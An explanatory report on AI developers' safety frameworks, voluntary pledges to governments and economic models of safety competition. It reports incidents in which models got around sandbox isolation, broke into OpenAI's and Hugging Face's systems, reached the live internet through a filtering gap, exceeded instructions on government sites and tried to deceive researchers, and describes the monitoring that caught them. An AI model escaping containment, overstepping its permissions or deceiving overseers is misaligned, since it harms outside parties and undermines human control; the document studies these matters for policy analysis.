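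Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, also depends on what rivals release. Its most serious risk category covers models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model that only matches what attackers can already get elsewhere falls outside that category, so a rival's careless release can loosen Meta's rule even if its text stays the same.

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework with some numerical limits. For example, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects. A limit like this does not change when a rival lowers its safety standards, although xAI chose the number and runs the test. The company had published a draft in February and promised a revised version within three months, but missed that deadline by more than three months.

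### Late and missing safety reports

All these policies depend on outsiders seeing test results, which developers have sometimes published late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a short report about six weeks after the launch.

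OpenAI has had a similar lapse. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, one day before publishing the new framework, and told the news site TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate safety report because it was not a frontier model. That description may have been fair, but OpenAI decides which releases count as major, and therefore which ones it has to report on.

Anyone can notice that a report is missing, so the chance of detection, *p*, was close to one in each of these cases. The penalty, *F*, was only bad press, though it may have had some effect, since both Google and xAI eventually published. But a late report is less useful, because customers are already using the model before outsiders can assess it.

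### The August slowdown

OpenAI's first halt of 2026 followed a break-in by its own models. In July, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to, the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

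OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a safer form, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an unreleased model called Astra. It said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own framework required. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

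The fullest account of a halt made without a law is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no start date given. Many other Astra jobs also remained paused until they met new security rules. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

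Some training and testing of Astra continued during this partial halt because it already met the stricter rules. The framework's wording arguably allowed this, since it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the new rules during the slowdown and judged for itself which work met them. In 2025 it had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in August 2026 it still described the next update as future work.

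In September, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes several weeks in which the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections. Astra was on sale by 11 September, five weeks after the first warning.

### The September pause

The next halt followed a smaller escape. On 20 September an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was training on search problems with a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety argument for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The first assumption failed, and OpenAI stopped the run. As quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it "subsequently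 decided to pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

The second assumption held. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, describes an automatic alarm within 15 minutes and an alert to human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones but still decided to abandon the affected run and start again with more measures to keep the model on task.

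OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, though some of the work probably stopped for less time. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. If the wider pause began then, it lasted about six days.

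ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer API ran as usual throughout. The company also released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week before 29 September (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

### The shelved model

On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar, citing a Wall Street Journal report, adds that in internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they had set.

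Beaumont describes the decision as a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the product line was delayed by one or two months. The company also lost some of what it had spent on the shelved version.

This decision is better evidence of restraint than the two pauses, because OpenAI acted on internal tests rather than in response to an escape onto someone else's systems, and it gave up a launch rather than some research time. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and businesses have good reason not to let one work in their accounts or code. Preventing this behavior protects buyers as well as bystanders, so a company might insist on it purely for commercial reasons.

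### What the halts cost

OpenAI has given few figures. In August it wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watched. Later it said that its decision to pause training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). None of these statements includes an estimate of lost sales.

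Postponing its next model may have hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt a company competing for customers, because OpenAI had more demand than it could serve that September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

OpenAI's rivals were also under pressure. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems during security tests. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Halts of one or two weeks were too short for a rival to train a new frontier model from scratch, but a rival with a finished model could have launched it while OpenAI waited.

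### Two readings of the halts

Supporters of voluntary action can argue that reputation and the fear of lawsuits made OpenAI accept real costs. Siddiqui writes that employees had resigned and former researchers had issued widely shared warnings. Condon describes pressure from lawmakers and technical experts. The threat of liability was more credible than it is for most AI harms, because Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and whose models had done it. The White House applied little pressure. President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

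However, California now requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them, so a company that ignores its own plan may face a penalty. OpenAI keeps a separate document for its legal duties and says some practices in its Preparedness Framework go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). So it is unclear how much of the August slowdown OpenAI could lawfully have skipped.

Sceptics can reply that short halts after embarrassing incidents are weak evidence about long, expensive ones. Both pauses followed escapes that OpenAI had to explain in public, and each time it resumed when it was satisfied with its repairs. It also had a selfish reason to stop, since the July break-in had compromised its own research systems. In the condition for keeping a safeguard, the benefit *b* was unusually high just after each incident, while the cost *c* of pausing for a week or two was small.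 A company that cared only about profit might well have made the same choices.

The changes that outlasted the pauses are harder to explain as publicity, because they add cost and delay to ordinary research long after an incident has left the news. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Under the monitoring rules it announced in August, staff must pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. But these measures also protect OpenAI from its own models, so they do not show how much it would spend purely to protect outsiders.

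OpenAI does not seem to think that its own restraint, or companies' concern for their reputations, is enough to hold every developer to a high standard. It argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and it has asked governments to enact safety requirements and to "shift incentives". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It has also promised to build voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support".

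A much harder case would distinguish between the two readings. Suppose OpenAI has a model that customers like and that behaves well for them, but its filter against biological weapons is too weak. No incident has reached the news, and a rival has just released a model of similar ability. If OpenAI held its model back for six months and lost customers, reputation and fear of liability would look strong enough to sustain restraint even when it loses business. If OpenAI released the model anyway, or used its clause on rivals to lower its requirements, the sceptics would have the better explanation.

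The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August is already a smaller test of the voluntary route. It uses computing power every day, and a competitor without it can use that power for research or customers. If OpenAI still devotes computing power to monitoring after a year or two without a public incident, that would count in favour of the voluntary route. Outsiders will be able to tell only if the company keeps publishing how much it uses or lets someone else check.

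## Joint pledges to governments: Washington 2023, Seoul 2024, Washington 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each wrote their own safety policies and can change them on their own. Leading developers have also made joint pledges to governments at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026.

A joint promise may last longer than one a company makes alone, because keeping a promise loses a company less business when every rival has promised the same safeguard. Companies also can't quietly edit a text that a government has published, and a government, unlike a customer, can respond to a broken promise by passing a law. But all three pledges were voluntary and carried no penalties, so their effect depended heavily on whether anyone could tell which companies had kept them.

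### The eight commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the first pledge in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, and Apple joined in July 2024. The three-page pledge lists eight commitments, which the companies intended to follow until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on their conduct up to the end of 2024. The average scores ranged widely:

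| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Share information about dangers with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Have staff and outside experts attack models to find flaws (red-teaming) | 35% |
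| Apply AI to problems such as climate change, and educate workers and citizens about it | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft and leaks | 23% |

The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then available. On a strict reading, a company that never built a stronger model had promised very little. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model.

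### How the scoring worked

The commitments were too vague to score directly, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and gave each company a 1 or 0 on each. For example, the promise to reward outsiders became two indicators: whether the company offered bounties or prizes for finding flaws in its models, and whether any existing bounty scheme covered AI. A company earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team if it named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or authority. Trust and safety teams deal with abuse of a company's products.

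Only documents published by the companies, such as blog posts, technical reports and usage policies, counted as evidence, not leaks, press reports or outside analyses. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the pledges. For instance, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what that would involve.

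OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. The mean was 53 percent. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Public reporting has extra weight in the total because seven of the 30 indicators concern it. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, the mean falls to 49 percent.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Being a large frontier developer seems to have mattered more than signing early. Inflection's score is consistent with their explanation, since it signed in July but scored only 37 percent, much like the September group. The other six July signatories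 averaged 74 percent, and they are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments.

### What published documents can prove

A score of 0 means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not mean the company broke its promise, since only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything.

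This matters most for model weights. Ten of the 16 companies scored nothing on protecting them. Palantir, a data-analysis company, also scored nothing according to the paper's summary, where the average is 17 percent, but it has full marks in the detailed scores, where the average is 23 percent. Companies are right to keep some details of their defences private, because those details would help thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, partly with general statements about secure research environments and access controls. Other companies could presumably have made similar statements if they were true.

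A score of 1 can also mislead, because it relies on the company's own account. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct had the opposite effect. Meta earned the point on protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The researchers rejected some claims, including one in which Salesforce cited its bounty scheme but had not said that the scheme covered its AI systems.

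The scores also cannot show that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. The researchers searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for something it already did before signing. It could also raise its score by publishing more without changing anything else.

The low average is still evidence about *p*, the chance that someone catches a breach. Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of documents and could not find adequate evidence for almost half the points, so a member of the public would have had little chance of noticing if a company had ignored several of its commitments.

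### Did companies keep the promises that paid?

The scores on public reporting fit well with a sceptic's expectation that companies would keep the promises that were good for business anyway. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also serves as advertising, but only five published the results of safety evaluations.

The score for labelling images and sound is high partly because half of the companies made no models of this kind and got all four points automatically, which added 13 percentage points to their totals. The eight that did make them averaged about 84 percent. Six of those got full marks, and all six sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind a leading industry standard for labelling, so they could keep this promise by following rules they help to write.

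Companies scored low on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored nothing. Secrecy cannot explain this, because a bounty attracts reports only if people know about it. Outside researchers who find flaws create bad publicity, so a company that thinks mainly of its image has good reason to neglect this commitment. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that companies' policies discourage such research by making people afraid of legal action.

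Other results fit the sceptic's view less well. Weights are among a developer's most valuable possessions, so commercial interest alone should lead it to guard them carefully. Companies may well do so without disclosing it, in which case the scores are no test of the sceptic's view on this point. None of the 16 earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which looks like cheap and pleasant publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies that agreed to give a government body, the US AI Safety Institute, direct access to their models for risk assessments, and the only ones whose red-teaming covered every area of risk in the text. Both sell to businesses that value caution, but so do Microsoft and IBM. Commercial interest explains what most companies published better than it explains why OpenAI and Anthropic went further.

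### Seoul, May 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The group was more international than the White House signatories and included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. xAI also signed. The main promise was that each company would publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This was narrower than the promises made in 2023.

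Many of the best-known signatories kept their pledge. Writing from Paris, Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI (xAI's was only a draft), an updated one from Google DeepMind, and a progress report from OpenAI. Anthropic had published its policy in 2023. These eight companies are half of the signatories, but Wildeford was giving examples and not a full count, so the other eight did not necessarily miss the deadline.

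The joint pledge in Seoul got companies to write safety frameworks, and it probably helped that a deadline for a public document is easy to check. But it didn't make the companies' rules any firmer, since each company could decide how strict its framework would be. Google's and Meta's frameworks from that February made some safeguards depend on what rivals did.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

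The 2023 commitments formally remained in place after the change of government in 2025, although the new administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump obtained another pledge on 29 September 2026, after several companies' models had broken into outside systems that summer. He also ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

Six companies signed the 2026 Washington pledge: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it an accord that "the whole industry could come to", quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not sign, and neither did any foreign company.

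The text fills one page, plus another for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control and audit:

- **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
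- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** independently assesses whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board** oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but that they were committing to them regardless.

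The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

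Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that existing controls had not always worked, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

The board committee may be the most useful addition. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears directly from the safety team and the auditor makes such warnings harder for executives to dismiss, if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

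Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges be precise, suit each signatory's business and let the public verify what companies do. The September text did poorly on all three counts. It set no deadlines and gave Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the same duties as OpenAI. The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires the findings to be published. An auditor can also confirm that a company's controls work as designed even when the design is too weak.

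### From September to December 2026

Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks.

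Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on the Accord. Another official began designing a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and similar incidents. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. But the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, and the leaders did not say what they would do to a company that ignored the warning.

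The Accord got its first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. Each of the six companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

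The news site Semafor said the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The meeting makes parts of the Accord easier to check. In January, journalists can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be awkward. The internal standards are much harder to judge, because each company sets its own. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

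None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so the Accord had not yet tested any company's commitment. Hiring an auditor costs these companies little, and Anthropic had already invited outside evaluators. The real test would come if an auditor advised delaying a profitable model. At least one economic model predicts that the Accord will not slow development. Companies in the chemical, nuclear and aviation industries have long checked themselves, with mixed results.

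### Trial runs for law

Supporters of joint pledges see them partly as a way to test future laws. Lawmakers can easily make mistakes when they regulate a new technology in advance. Wildeford cites as a warning the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose full reviews of a project's effects sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy. If companies have already tried a safety practice, lawmakers can see what it costs and whether it works. U.S. airlines, for example, adopted technical standards through their industry associations before the government based formal rules on them.

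California, New York and the EU now legally require the kind of safety framework that AI companies first published voluntarily. Draft state and federal rules also include internal controls and outside audits, two of the Accord's main elements, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Because they signed the Accord, the six companies will find it harder to tell Congress that audits are unworkable. Once they are paying for auditors, they will have a reason to want their competitors to pay for them too.

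A pledge may have some legal effect even without a new statute. When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. Wildeford argues that a widely adopted safety practice can become part of what a court considers reasonable care, so a developer that skips it would be easier to sue. That would raise *pF* above zero in the condition for keeping a safeguard. But courts are likely to give more weight to what companies do than to what they have signed, so a practice that most signatories neglect would have little effect.

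The main reply is that a pledge can take the place of a law. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap while Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", but Sacks said companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

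Wildeford supports pledges as a first step but accepts much of this, pointing to Google as an example. After staff protests in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but it removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. The gradual route from pledge to law also suited aviation because the industry had decades to learn from its failures, whereas AI systems can go from guessing at random on a task to outperforming people within two or three years.

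The Accord has probably done little to delay federal law so far, because Congress was already deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had overtaken an earlier House task force's proposals and that consensus was "elusive". State legislatures have kept passing AI laws, though many cover narrower subjects such as chatbots. The objection would be much stronger if a serious federal bill came close to passing and its opponents cited the Accord as a reason to reject it.

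One weakness in the argument for trial runs is that lawmakers learn from a trial only if someone records the results. The 2023 signatories left such patchy records that outsiders couldn't tell which commitments had been practical. The auditors hired under the Accord should produce much better records. But if only the companies' boards see the reports, Congress won't know what the six companies' auditors found.

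## Economic models of safety under competition

Researchers who model AI companies disagree about whether competition makes AI safer. In some models, rival firms spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit, while in others they race towards a catastrophe that would ruin them all. The models differ mainly in what the companies compete for and who bears the losses when something goes wrong.

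### Accidents that hurt a firm's own business

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, describes a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider loses nothing directly, and profits from safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

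The companies act in four steps, and at each step they know what has happened so far:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency negotiates its fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and their decisions together determine the prices.

Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples a company collects for it. More examples make accidents rarer, but each one helps less than the one before, so an agency stops when the next example would cost more than it saves. The number it adds is

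k = max(0, kₘ − n^ρ)

where kₘ is the total level of safety the agency wants and n is the number of examples the provider used. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. In words, the agency subtracts what the provider has supplied from what it wants, and makes up any difference.

Suppose an agency wants a level of 100 and ρ is one half. If the provider uses 3,600 examples, they are worth 60 of the agency's own, so the agency adds 40. If the provider uses 6,400, they are worth 80, so the agency adds 20 and the total is still 100. The total rises above 100 only if the provider uses more than 10,000.

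Competition leads agencies to aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, but some of those sales come from its rivals. The agency counts them as a gain, although the industry gains nothing from them. Suppose there are m agencies, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. Each agency then gives a cut in its accident costs (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times the weight that the industry would give it. With four agencies and γ = 0.5, this ratio is 2. If doubling the examples halves the accidents, each agency aims for about 41 percent more safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

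That may still be too little safety, because customers also gain from the lower prices that fewer accidents allow. In the same example, the agencies aim for about 6 percent less safety than would be best for companies and customers together, and this comparison leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Adding agencies doesn't necessarily help, because each then sells less and has less to gain from preventing accidents.

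The provider may invest less in safety training than would maximise the industry's profit, because it pays for the training before it negotiates and then gets only part of the benefit. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription and also train the model themselves. If the provider wins half of the gain in each negotiation and ρ is one half, it collects only a quarter of the examples that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies would jointly be willing to pay for more examples, but each one negotiates separately.

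In this model, a legal safety floor for the agencies' finished products changes nothing if it is at or below kₘ, because the products already reach that level. A higher floor makes the agencies add training, and the provider either maintains or increases its own investment. A floor on the provider's model may lead agencies to do less themselves, but the total never falls. Safety floors reduce profit, and a very strict one could lead agencies not to use AI or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement.

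The model covers errors that embarrass the firm responsible, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. A firm keeps a safeguard when *b* + *pF* ≥ *c*. The model shows how the market's payment *b* can be large for some safeguards, but it doesn't apply to those that protect the public from disasters.

### How a weak floor can lower safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that weak legal minimums can reduce safety. Their model has a developer, who builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist, who adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

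In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Suppose the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer brings the system to a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625, which leaves a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer can now add no safety itself, because the law requires the specialist to supply whatever is missing. The specialist brings the product to exactly 0.49 and keeps a profit of about 0.005, barely enough to stay in business. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

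The fall can be much larger. With the same equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes it profitable for the developer to stop investing, so a floor of 0.38 would reduce safety to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor has this effect for any division of revenue that gives each company a share.

Regulating both companies and setting higher requirements produces a better outcome. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not get this result by promising each other to invest more. Once the developer had brought the system to 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1.0. The developer can foresee this, so it would not trust the specialist's promise. Regulation solves this commitment problem, so both companies have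 a reason to ask for it.

Weak floors don't backfire in Tsoy's model, which *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* attributes to that model's simplified costs and less detailed account of competition and bargaining. The cost assumptions matter most for how the specialist responds to the developer. Tsoy's agencies pay the same for every example and aim for a fixed total, so they make up the difference if the provider cuts back, with or without a law. In the other model, each further step costs the specialist more than the last, and without a law it adds the same 0.25 whatever level of safety it receives from the developer. A developer that cuts back therefore makes the final product less safe and loses revenue. The floor removes that penalty by forcing the specialist to compensate.

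Which economic model fits better depends on how real customers respond to a less safe system. A bank that tests its chatbot until it meets a fixed internal standard behaves like Tsoy's agencies. A start-up that spends two weeks on safety regardless of which AI model it buys behaves more like the specialist. Neither paper has data on how customers respond. A lawmaker who doesn't know has good reason to avoid a low minimum safety requirement that covers only the firms adapting an AI model.

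### What buyers pay for

Both supply-chain models assume that someone earns more when the product is safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this holds for many kinds of accident, because spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on a better product. Fierce competition should then lead companies to spend a good deal on preventing accidents. But the paper also argues that companies neglect research into catastrophic risks, and cites a growing number of reports that leading developers have rushed their tests for dangerous abilities.

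There are more arguments than data about what buyers actually pay for. The survey about hypothetical AI subscriptions estimated what people would pay for privacy, which protects the buyer. A study of what people would pay for a filter that protects strangers would better test the race-to-the-top argument, but such evidence is hard to find.

Companies' choice of AI models gives some indication of what they value. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on American firms' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), firms adopt these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

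None of those reasons is about safety, but they don't prove that the buyers are indifferent to it. A company that downloads a model can add its own safety training, and Tsoy's formula predicts that it will if the original developer supplied little. DoorDash presumably still wants a chatbot that is polite to its customers. The purchases are stronger evidence against the idea that businesses will pay extra for protection against catastrophic misuse, because a company that runs the weights itself can leave out a filter that brings it no benefit.

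Other models deal with catastrophes, and in those competition looks much worse.

### A race with a shared catastrophe

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that frontier developers compete to finish first and don't consider customers' payments in their decisions. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A larger share shortens what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

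A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stood to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, each company keeps a valuable business, and one also wins a commercial prize. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning the prize.

Delay can reduce the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff period to get a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The benefit of delay, V, is the amount by which one more month lowers H, so a V of 1 percent means that H falls by 0.01.

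Suppose a common rule sets the same pace for all N companies. One more month postpones everyone's payoff, which costs r, the monthly discount rate. The companies as a group don't lose the prize, since one of them still wins it. They also get the full reduction in hazard, so the rule that is best for them accepts the extra month if

V ≥ r

The calculation changes for a company that delays alone while its rivals keep going:

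- It runs only one of the N projects, so its delay lowers the total hazard by V/N.
- It still loses r by postponing its own payoff.
- It becomes less likely to win the prize. A month's lead multiplies a company's odds against each rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much speed matters. If all the companies were level, falling slightly behind lowers a company's chance of winning, 1/N, at a rate of κ(N − 1)/N² per month. When the prize is a share π of everything the companies could gain together, this costs the company κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff.

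The company therefore accepts the month if V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the threshold for a racing company:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan's main example has three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a κ of 0.075 and a prize worth half the total. Under the common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 percent. For a racing company, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent, 33 times as high. A month of delay that lowered the hazard by 5 percent would greatly benefit the companies as a group, but none of them would accept it alone.

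The difference has a large effect on how fast they go:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| The best common rule for the companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
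| The best common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The unrestricted rule nearly stops capability research. Progress continues because computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes large. A government could more easily defend a one-year delay, but that leaves the probability of catastrophe at 47 percent. Even the stricter rule maximises only the companies' own payoff, which excludes the benefits to consumers and the losses to everyone else.

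### What one company, or an audit, can achieve

If one of the three companies cuts its research to 0.06 percent while the other two remain free to choose, those two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

This partly rebuts the claim that pausing only gives the lead to a competitor. But about 14 of the 18 percentage points come from Gan's assumption that each company creates a third of the hazard, so one that nearly stops removes most of its share. If the remaining companies could create almost as much danger on their own, a lone pause would achieve much less. Their reaction also depends on the value of the prize. If the prize is smaller, they may speed up when one company slows down slightly.

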